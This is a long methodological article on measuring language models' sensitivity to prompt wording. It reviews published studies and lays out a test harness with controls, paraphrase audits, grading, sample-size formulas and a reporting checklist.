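The average brittleness score is 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models, but most of the human figure is probably noise. Changing "or" to "and" is very unlikely to affect how offensive a comment seems, yet the human score for that change is 0.31. Two groups of ten people will differ by about that much even when the wording is the same. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their smaller human samples inflate the divergence. Giving the base prompt to a second group of ten would have measured the noise directly, and using only ten of each model's replies would have made the human and model scores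 comparable.

The significance tests are more informative, though they probably find too many effects. With 18 tests across the two tasks, about one p-value should fall below 0.05 by chance. The tests also treat answers to different texts as independent, although each person labeled 20 texts and a harsh rater would affect all 20 labels. The two results with p-values below 0.001 are the most convincing. Both came from replacing the answer options, the change that also moved the models most. Some of that shift is unavoidable, since a seven-point scale has no exact equivalent in five labels.

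Li and colleagues also conclude that typos and reversing the order of labels affect people less than they affect models. Their tests only partly support this, since people's answers shifted significantly when the offensiveness labels were reversed and when the emotion labels contained typos.

### Ambiguity and bias

If people and models both change their answers, the task may be ambiguous. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested this on 14 classification tasks from political science. The three researchers and 13 models labeled 100 texts per task under the same written rules. Two models drawn at random gave different labels about 8% of the time on texts where the people agreed, and about 25% of the time where the people were split. Most models were also more sensitive to small prompt changes on the texts that divided people. A dataset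 with many borderline texts will therefore make most models look more brittle.

Clearer instructions should reduce disagreement that comes from ambiguity. For one task, Nakamura and colleagues added sharper definitions and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the three human annotators rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The annotators had labeled the same texts before, so practice may have helped. But most of the recent models, which had no memory of the first round, also agreed more with the annotators. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, did worse with the longer instructions.

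Human answers can shift because of bias as well as ambiguity in the task. Reversing a list of labels doesn't make a comment harder to judge, so if people answer differently, they have a bias toward certain positions in the list. A model with the same bias is still unreliable. A human baseline shows how much sensitivity is normal, but the tester still has to decide how much is acceptable.

The human baseline can also show that a model's answers change too little. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), researchers reworded items in ways that changed their meaning. Human ratings moved by 2.20 points on average and GPT-4's by only 0.42, so a test that rewarded stability alone would have ranked GPT-4 above the people.

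### Opinion questions

In *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) used GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each of 200 opinion questions. They required five models to answer "Yes", "No" or "Neither" at temperature 0. The consistency rate is the share of answers to a question's paraphrases that match the most common answer for that question. DeepSeek Reasoner, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 90% or 91%.

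These scores make a model look steadier than it is. A model that chose between yes and no by coin toss would score 69%, because the most common of five answers always appears at least three times. At 90% consistency, two paraphrases of the same question would get different answers between 13% and 20% of the time.

A model can also score well by giving nearly every question the same answer. If a model answers yes to 90% of questions in both forms, its answers would match 82% of the time even if they were unrelated. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement, so an observed match of 88% gives a kappa of only 0.33. Kappa was 0.64 to 0.67 for the three steadiest models but 0.31 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B.

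Alhetelah and Ahmad had one person check the paraphrases, and about 7% needed small corrections. Some paraphrases that passed the check still changed the question. One original question is whether higher education should be free for students, and a paraphrase is whether it would be fair to make university accessible "without financial burden". Someone who supports grants for poorer students but not free tuition for all could answer no to the first and yes to the second without contradicting themselves.

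## Building the harness: what the cases share and where they differ

Five of the experiments covered so far differ at almost every step of the test:

| Study | Alteration | Check on meaning | Grader | Calls per prompt | Main metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romanou and colleagues | Fifteen edits, most of them by rule | People judged 840 pairs, GPT-5 judged 2,400 | Filter that reads an answer tag | 1 | Largest drop in each group, brittleness score |
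| Kostić and colleagues | Synonyms or new grammar | Instructions to the rewriting model | Exact match on MMLU | 1 | Accuracy drop |
| Faghih and colleagues | Paraphrased questions | Three automatic filters, people on a sample | Three labels for facts, matching values for math | 1 | Mismatch, conflict share |
| Hua and colleagues | Twelve templates | None on the questions, which stay the same | Fixed rules against a model judge | 1 | Spread of accuracy, rank correlation |
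| Zhang and colleagues | Ten gibberish contexts | None needed | Model judge | 20 without a context, 2 with each | Instability, worst-tail loss |

None of these studies both rewords the questions and repeats its calls. A harness that does both can separate the effect of wording from random variation, and an audit of the variants deals with damaged questions. The design here puts 500 items to each model in six versions. For the planet question, the versions are:

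| Version | Text | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Base prompt | Which of these planets has the shortest year? (A) Venus (B) Mercury (C) Mars (D) Earth | B, Mercury |
| Harmless edit | The same, with an extra line break before the options | B, Mercury |
| Paraphrase 1 | Which of these planets takes the least time to go round the Sun? | B, Mercury |
| Paraphrase 2 | Which of these planets orbits the Sun in the fewest days? | B, Mercury |
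| Reordered options | The base question with (A) Earth (B) Mars (C) Mercury (D) Venus | C, Mercury |
| Changed meaning | Which of these planets has the longest year? | C, Mars |

### Choosing and cleaning the items

The items should be drawn at random from the dataset. Flip rates depend heavily on difficulty, so a tester who picks the items can push the rate up or down. *SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025), a robustness test from NVIDIA, found that when only the random seed changed, 85% of answers to the easiest MATH problems stayed the same, compared with 29.6% for the hardest. A very easy dataset is also a poor choice, because a model that is nearly always right will rarely change its answers.

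Someone then has to check that each item has exactly one right answer and that the gold label matches it. A wrong label can reverse the sign of a result. If the dataset listed Venus as the answer to the planet question, a variant that switched the model from the right answer to Venus would raise its measured accuracy.

Two other faults matter only because the harness will alter the items. Options such as "both A and B" stop making sense when the order changes, so the benchmark has to exclude those items. The original question, "Which planet has the shortest year?", needs the words "of these", because otherwise the right answer to the changed-meaning version would be Neptune, which isn't among the options. Some items will fail these checks, so it is sensible to draw about 600 to end up with 500.

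### Changing one part of the prompt at a time

Habba, Dahan and colleagues (2025), in *A Task-Agnostic Framework for Multi-Prompt Generation*, present PromptSuite, a free tool that splits a prompt into four parts and alters whichever ones the tester selects:

| Part | Base prompt | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Reply with one letter. | Give only the letter of your answer. |
| Format | (A) Venus | A. Venus |
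| Worked examples | None | Two solved questions before this one |
| Question | Which of these planets has the shortest year? | Which of these planets takes the least time to go round the Sun? |

The tool can paraphrase instructions, add typos or spacing to any part, and change the number, choice and order of the worked examples. It can also surround the question with related text that doesn't affect the answer.

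Changing the parts separately is worthwhile because their effects vary by model and task, which a test that changed everything at once would miss. Habba and colleagues found that changing the worked examples made Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy vary widely on GPQA Diamond but hardly at all on the other two tasks in that experiment. For GPT-4o mini, the format barely mattered on GPQA Diamond and mattered more on SQuAD.

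Their headline ranges are less informative. GPT-4o mini's accuracy on GPQA Diamond ran from 20% to 50% across up to 25 variations, but they used only 50 questions. Even if no variation were better than another, and the model had an independent 35% chance of answering each question correctly every time, the best of 25 variations would beat the worst by about 26 points on average. Real questions differ in difficulty, which would narrow the gap, but chance alone would still produce a wide range over many variations of a small test.

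Combining alterations quickly becomes expensive because the number of prompts multiplies. Three instructions and three formats make nine prompts per question. *DOVE*, by Habba, Arviv and colleagues, varied five features of multiple-choice prompts, producing more than 6,500 versions of each question. Collecting 250 million replies from small open-weight models took about 5,000 GPU hours, which would cost over $25,000 on a cloud service. A tester who pays per call is better off with a few versions that each change one thing, although this misses interactions like those between Brittlebench's paired edits. A few versions can be enough for some purposes. On ARC-Challenge, Hua and colleagues got similar results with 12 templates and with more than 100.

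The six versions here keep the instruction fixed and alter the question and the order of its options. A tester who cares more about instructions or typos can vary those instead. It helps to test typos at two rates, such as 5% and 20% of words, because a loss in accuracy that doesn't grow with the number of typos probably has another cause. When Romanou and colleagues added more typos to each prompt, the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B fell fairly steadily.

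The model that writes the paraphrases should not be one of the models under test. Kostić and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B in both roles. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) did the same with GPT-4o mini on clinical questions, and advises caution about that model's results because the paraphrases may reflect its own style. A model might handle its own phrasing better and so appear less brittle than the others. Two outside generators, preferably from different companies, are better than one. The harness should report their results separately, since the choice of generator can change the drop as much as it did in Bentham and Srikumar's test.

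### When the right answer moves

Reordering the options leaves the question intact but changes which letter is correct. SCORE includes a reordering test and two others, and EleutherAI's test software now contains the code. The reordering test puts the right answer at A for every question, then at B for every question, and so on. The second test uses ten differently worded instructions, and the third keeps the prompt fixed and uses five random seeds at temperature 0.7.

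Nalbandyan and colleagues summarize each test with a consistency rate, the share of pairs of answers to a question that match. Suppose a model answers the planet question ten times, seven times with Mercury and three times with Venus. Ten answers make 45 pairs. Both answers are Mercury in 21 of them and Venus in 3, so the consistency rate is 24/45, or 53%. This is 1 minus the disagreement rate over all pairs. (The formula printed in the paper counts every pair twice, so the definition in its text is the one to use.)

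The table shows consistency rates on MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question:

| Model | Mean accuracy over ten instructions | Ten instructions | Reordered options | Five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 72.8 | 79.8 | 83.1 | 83.3 |
| Mistral Large 123B | 63.6 | 70.2 | 79.1 | 76.0 |
| Qwen2 72B | 62.1 | 72.2 | 76.2 | 86.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.4 | 47.9 | 59.6 | 54.4 |
| Qwen2 7B | 41.3 | 49.1 | 65.9 | 92.5 |

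The seed column can't serve as a noise floor for the other two. Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 8B changed more answers when only the seed changed than when the options moved, probably because the tests used different temperatures. SCORE calls the seed test "non-greedy", which implies that the other tests always took the most probable token and so had less randomness. A harness should measure its noise floor with the same settings as its other tests.

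Before comparing answers, the harness has to convert each letter back to the option it stands for. In the reordered planet question, "C" means Mercury and agrees with "B" in the base prompt, while a second "B" would mean Mars. The SCORE paper describes comparing letters, but the software must have converted them first, because raw letters could not have produced the published consistency rate of 83.1% for Llama 3.1 405B. The model was right about 73% of the time, so both answers were right in at least 46% of pairs. The right letter differed between orderings, so a raw comparison would have counted those pairs as inconsistent, leaving a consistency rate of at most 54%.

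Placing every right answer at the same letter is a good way to expose a model's preference for that letter, but it measures accuracy poorly. On AGIEval, a collection of questions from standardized exams, Mistral Nemo 12B scored between 35.9% and 65.1% depending on where the right answer was. In DOVE, one model's accuracy on HellaSwag ranged from 1% to 99% across prompts. One of DOVE's orderings always puts the correct option first. A model that always picked the first option would score 100% on that ordering and close to 0% if the correct option were always last. The harness here shuffles each item's options separately and spreads the right answers evenly over the letters. A model that favors one letter will then change many answers while its accuracy stays about the same, and the tester can still break accuracy down by letter.

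SCORE also shows why every instruction should be read before it is used. One of its ten tells the model to reply with only a single letter and then to finish with a sentence containing that letter. This instruction lowered accuracy for every model on both multiple-choice datasets, probably because it stopped models from reasoning before they answered, which the other nine allowed. Nalbandyan and colleagues call the drop a "curious phenomenon" and leave the instruction out of their main analysis. Another instruction, for AGIEval, refers to ten possible answers but lists only five.

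### Three controls

Repeating an identical prompt gives the noise floor. The harness already sends every version four times, so this control needs no extra prompts. Some test software caches replies and reuses them when a prompt is repeated. The tester has to turn caching off, or every repeat will match and the measured noise floor will be zero.

The harmless edit measures how much a model reacts to any change in the text. An extra line break can't damage a question, so there is no damage for an audit to find. If the line break changes as many answers as a paraphrase does, the model is sensitive to small disturbances in general, and its reaction to the paraphrase is little evidence of sensitivity to wording. An edit that doesn't affect a reader may still harm a model's performance, as the padding results in Brittlebench showed.

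The changed-meaning version keeps the benchmark from rewarding a model that ignores the question, such as one that answers B to everything. Qwen2 7B is a less extreme case, since it was the most consistent model in SCORE across seeds but among the least accurate. When "shortest" becomes "longest", the answer should change from Mercury to Mars. A model that still answers Mercury may have memorized the item, or may be matching "planet" and "year" to a familiar answer.

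The best measure here is how often a model that answered the base prompt correctly repeats that answer after the prompt's meaning has changed. Accuracy on the new question is less useful because the new question may be harder.

These versions take more work than paraphrases because each needs a new gold label. The tester can reverse the comparison in many factual questions, change a number in a math problem and recompute the answer, or change the passage a question is about. *Evaluating Prompt Brittleness and Robustness in Large Language Models* (Sanghvi, 2026), a master's project that sent about 11,759 queries to two Gemini models, lists a "document swap control" among its prompt variations. If the new document no longer supports the old answer, a model that repeats that answer isn't using the document.

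### Filtering, auditing and freezing

Automatic checks come first because they take little effort. Simple rules can confirm that a paraphrase keeps every number, negation and technical term. A model that neither wrote the paraphrases nor is being tested can then judge whether the gold label is still the single best answer. If a paraphrase fails, the harness requests a new one, up to three times. If none passes, the harness removes the item from all six versions so that every version covers the same items.

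At this scale, people can read everything that passes. Two paraphrases of each of 500 items make 1,000 texts, or about 17 hours of reading at a minute each. Reading only a sample could miss enough damage to distort the result. If 3% of the paraphrases were damaged, the accuracy of a model that scores 85% could fall by 1.8 points, which would account for more than half of a 3-point drop. A reader who found no faults in a sample of 100 still couldn't rule out a damage rate of 3%.

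Readers should know the subject and mark the right answer themselves before they see the gold label. In PromptSuite's audit, two people judged that 96 of 100 paraphrased instructions kept their meaning. One of the failures replaced "sentiment" with "emotional tone", a change that a hurried reader could miss. The second planet paraphrase has a similar fault. Venus rotates once in 243 Earth days and orbits the Sun in 225, so anyone who counts each planet's own rotations could argue that Venus has the fewest days in its year. Most people would take "days" to mean Earth days, but a careful auditor would replace the phrase with "in the shortest time".

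The tester must then freeze the set before any tested model sees a prompt, by saving all the prompts, gold labels and option orders in one file and publishing a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. Otherwise the tester will be tempted to look hardest for faults in the paraphrases that models failed. Removing faulty items from that group alone would shrink the measured drop, even if the other paraphrases had just as many faults. If a fault turns up later, the fair remedy is to check every item for it without looking at the results, and to report the figures before and after the correction.

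### Calling the model and keeping records

The harness puts all 12,000 calls in random order and sends each as a new conversation. In outline:

```
calls = every combination of item, version and repeat (1 to 4)
shuffle(calls)

for call in calls:
    reply  = send(model, call.prompt, settings)   # no saved replies
    if reply is incomplete: log it and try again, up to 3 times
    letter = find_letter(reply)
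    answer = option that the letter stands for in this version
    if no letter found: ask the judge, or mark as unreadable
    save(call, reply, answer, mark)

for version in all versions except the base prompt:
    for item in items:
        drop    = mean base mark - mean version mark
        between = share of base-version pairs that differ
        within  = mean share of pairs that differ inside each prompt
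        effect  = between - within
    report the mean drop and mean effect over all items
    find intervals by resampling whole items
```

The changed-meaning version is an exception, since its answers are supposed to differ. The harness reports only how often the old answer survives.

Each call leaves one record:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Item | planet-017 |
| Version and repeat | Reordered options, 3 of 4 |
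| Generator | Shuffling rule, seed 41 |
| Prompt | The full text sent |
| Option order | Earth, Mars, Mercury, Venus |
| Model version | The exact name the API returned, with any fingerprint |
| Settings | Default temperature, low reasoning effort, 4,000-token limit |
| Date and time | December 3, 2026, 14:07 UTC |
| Raw response | "The answer is C." |
| Parsed answer | Mercury |
| Grading route | Pattern |
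| Mark | Right |

The raw response is the most valuable field because it lets the tester fix a faulty parser and regrade everything without paying for new calls. Habba and colleagues keep a similar record in DOVE, including the sampling settings, the full response and the name of the grading method.

They tested only open-weight models, partly because commercial services may alter prompts in ways they don't disclose, for example to make them safer. A black-box tester can't check for this, so results from a commercial service describe that service on particular dates. This is another reason to record the time of every call.

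### Keeping the grader steady

Most multiple-choice replies can be scored using only a pattern and the option order. The judge scores written answers and any multiple-choice replies the pattern can't match. It needs its own settings because, unlike the tested model, it is a measuring instrument. It should run at the lowest temperature its API accepts.

In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) show that temperature can greatly affect how consistently a model judge scores. They gave judges the same 100 replies five times with an identical prompt. Near temperature 0, the scores matched 89.8% of the time and kappa was 0.89. At temperature 0.7, kappa fell to 0.39.

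Rewording the judge's prompt also changed the judge's scores. Five models used five wordings of the instructions to rate answers from 1 to 5 against a gold answer. Agreement between the wordings, measured by kappa, averaged 0.47 and ranged from 0.20 for Qwen3-VL to 0.85 for gpt-oss-120b. Ten people who received the reworded instructions across the study's tasks had a kappa of 0.80. The judging prompt therefore belongs in the frozen file with everything else.

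In the same study, yes-or-no judgments were slightly less consistent than ratings on a scale after Subasic and colleagues corrected for chance. Their yes-or-no questions concerned vague qualities, such as whether a reply was interesting. Whether "the innermost planet" matches "Mercury" is a much clearer question, so the finding may not apply to a judge asked only whether an answer matches.

### How many items

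The number of items depends on the smallest drop worth detecting and on how often answers flip. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for paired tests. With *F* for the flip rate and *d* for the drop, the number of items is

*N* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*F* − *d*²) / *d*².

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%, meaning that the test will detect a real drop of size *d* four times out of five. With one call per prompt and 11% of items flipping, a 3-point drop needs

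7.85 × (0.11 − 0.0009) / 0.0009 = about 950 items.

A 1-point drop needs about 8,600. Detecting a drop a third as large takes nine times as many items.

Rearranging the formula gives the smallest drop that a test of a given size can reliably detect, roughly 2.8 × √(*F*/*N*). Fewer flips make the same test more sensitive. In *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), a gain of 3.0 points was stronger evidence than a gain of 3.5 on the same number of questions, because fewer answers had flipped. Very small tests can reliably detect only large effects. *SudoBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents respect limits on what they may do, has 45 items in each comparison. With ten flips, it can reliably detect only effects of about 18.5 points or more.

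A common shortcut for calculating sample size gives only half the items needed. For accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.30 between the two sets of marks, Kotawala calculates that a paired test needs 1,028 items. The shortcut starts with 736, which the calculator G\*Power and the R package pwr return as the size of each group in an unpaired test. It then multiplies 736 by 1 − 0.30 to allow for the pairing, which gives 515.

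A test can also be too small to detect a difference reliably even when its *p*-value is just under 0.05. On 10,042 HellaSwag questions, Gemma 7B beat Llama 3 8B by 0.46 points, with *p* = 0.049. If that is the true gap, a new test of the same size would show a significant difference only about half the time. Detecting the gap reliably would take about twice as many questions.

### A budget of 12,000 calls

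Running 500 items in six versions, four times each, takes 12,000 calls per model. The cost depends mostly on the length of the replies. At an illustrative price of $10 per million output tokens, 500-token replies would cost $60 per model, and a reasoning model that wrote 5,000 tokens per reply would cost $600. Writing the paraphrases and judging unclear replies adds a little to the cost. The 17 hours of reading may cost more than the calls, but testers pay for them only once, however many models they test.

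The same number of calls could cover more items with fewer repeats. Let *F*₀ be the noise floor for flips, averaged over the two prompts, and *r* the number of repeats. The variance of an item's measured change is then approximately

(*F* − *F*₀) + *F*₀/*r*,

because averaging repeats reduces only the random part. The table gives the smallest drop that 12,000 calls can reliably detect when the flip rate is 11%:

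| Items | Repeats | Noise floor 8% | Noise floor 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 2.1 points | 2.1 points |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2.3 points | 2.8 points |
| 500 | 4 | 2.8 points | 3.9 points |

Using more items always makes a smaller drop detectable, but measuring the noise floor takes at least two calls per prompt. A thousand items with two repeats is therefore the better design when good items are plentiful and someone can read 2,000 paraphrases. Five hundred items with four repeats makes sense when clean items or expert readers are scarce, and it measures each item more precisely. In either design, the changed-meaning version needs only one call per item, which saves 1,500 of the 12,000 calls.

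### From replies to results

Here are invented results for one model that answered 85.0% of the base prompts correctly, with a noise floor of 8.0% on those prompts alone:

| Version | Accuracy | Drop, 95% interval | *p* | Flip rate | Noise floor | Excess flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless edit | 84.8 | 0.2 ± 1.4 | 0.78 | 8.6 | 8.1 | 0.5 |
| Paraphrase 1 | 82.8 | 2.2 ± 1.9 | 0.021 | 10.9 | 8.4 | 2.5 |
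| Paraphrase 2 | 82.5 | 2.5 ± 1.9 | 0.011 | 11.4 | 8.6 | 2.8 |
| Reordered options | 84.1 | 0.9 ± 2.0 | 0.39 | 12.0 | 8.8 | 3.2 |

The noise floor in each row is the average of the floors for the base prompt and the version. Most of the flips would have happened even if the prompt had not changed. The square root of the flip rate's excess over the noise floor gives the typical change in the chance of a right answer, which is about 16 points for the first paraphrase.

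McNemar's test requires one mark per prompt, but here each prompt has four. So the harness averages the four marks, takes the difference for each item, and computes a *p*-value from the mean difference divided by its standard error.

The intervals can come from the same standard errors or from resampling. To resample, the software draws 500 items at random from the 500, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all the replies to each item together and recomputes every metric. After 2,000 rounds, the middle 95% of each metric's values form its interval. Drawing individual replies instead would make the interval too narrow.

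When items come in groups, such as several questions about one passage, the software should draw whole groups. Kotawala examined the nine gaps between neighboring models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro. Four gaps were too small for the benchmark to resolve when the analysis treated the questions as independent, and six were too small when it treated the benchmark's 14 subjects as groups.

Making four comparisons raises the probability that at least one will be significant by chance. Holm's procedure, which *LLMAdBench* (2026) uses with McNemar's test, corrects for this. The tester sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3, and so on, stopping at the first value above its threshold. In the table, the second paraphrase has the smallest *p*-value, 0.011, which is below 0.0125, so its drop is significant. The next value, 0.021, is above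 0.0167, so none of the other drops are. These two drops differ by only 0.3 points, so the result does not show that the second paraphrase was worse.

With five models there would be 20 comparisons, and the smallest *p*-value would have to be below 0.0025. Planning for that threshold nearly doubles the number of items needed to detect a 3-point drop, from about 950 to 1,800. Naming one or two main comparisons before the test begins, and describing the others as exploratory, requires fewer items.

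### What to report

A reader should be able to check the result from the report and the published files:

| Part of the report | Contents |
|---|---|
| Items | Source, number drawn, number removed and the reasons, checksum of the frozen file |
| Variants | An example of each, the rules or prompts that made them, the generators |
| Audit | Who read the variants, how many they read, how many they rejected |
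| Model | Exact version, settings, first and last date of the calls |
| Grading | Patterns, the judge and its prompt, agreement with people, agreement with itself |
| Missing answers | Unreadable, refused and incomplete replies for each version |
| Accuracy | Base accuracy and the drop for each version, with intervals, counting unreadable replies as wrong and leaving them out |
| Changed answers | Flip and disagreement rates for each version, with their noise floors |
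| Controls | Effect of the harmless edit, share of old answers that survived a change of meaning |
| Comparisons | How many the tester ran, which ones were planned, the correction |
| Data | Every record, if the dataset's license allows it |

The drop and the flip rate should appear side by side, with separate rows for each generator and each kind of edit. A single overall score would depend on how many versions of each kind the tester included.

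### Reading the results together

Many single results have several possible causes, and the controls help to choose between them:

| Results | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Large drop on the same items in every model | Damaged variants | Read those items again, along with a sample of the others |
| Large drop on different items in each model | Sensitivity to wording | Repeat with a new set of paraphrases |
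| Drop with one generator's paraphrases only | Faults or odd style in that generator's writing | Compare the two sets by hand |
| Drop that disappears without the unreadable replies | Change in the format of replies | Read the raw replies and fix the parser |
| Steady accuracy, flips close to the noise floor | Random variation | Report the noise floor as the main finding |
| Steady accuracy, flips well above the noise floor | Gains and losses that cancel out | List the items that changed most and call them again |
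| Similar excess flips from the paraphrases and the harmless edit | Sensitivity to any change in the text | Try other harmless edits |
| Accuracy that depends on the letter of the right answer | Preference for a position | Report accuracy by letter |
| Few flips, but old answers survive a change of meaning | Memorized items or a habit of ignoring details | Test new questions of the same kind |
| Different results at the start and end of the run | An update to the model | Discard the run and repeat it |

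Two models may lose right answers on the same items simply because difficult questions tend to trip up every model. A harmless edit, such as an extra line break, shows how much overlap to expect. Suppose the two models share 20% of their lost items after the line break and 60% after a paraphrase. The line break can't have changed what the questions mean, so the extra overlap suggests that some of the paraphrases did. Someone still has to read the items, since an odd but valid phrase could have the same effect.

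In the invented results, both paraphrases produced about five times as many excess flips as the line break, so the model was reacting to more than the mere fact that the text had changed. The two generators also gave similar drops in accuracy, so a fault in one of them is unlikely to explain the result. Reordering the options barely changed accuracy but caused the most excess flips, which could happen if the model prefers certain letters. To check for this preference, the tester can compare accuracy when the right answer is A with accuracy when it is D.
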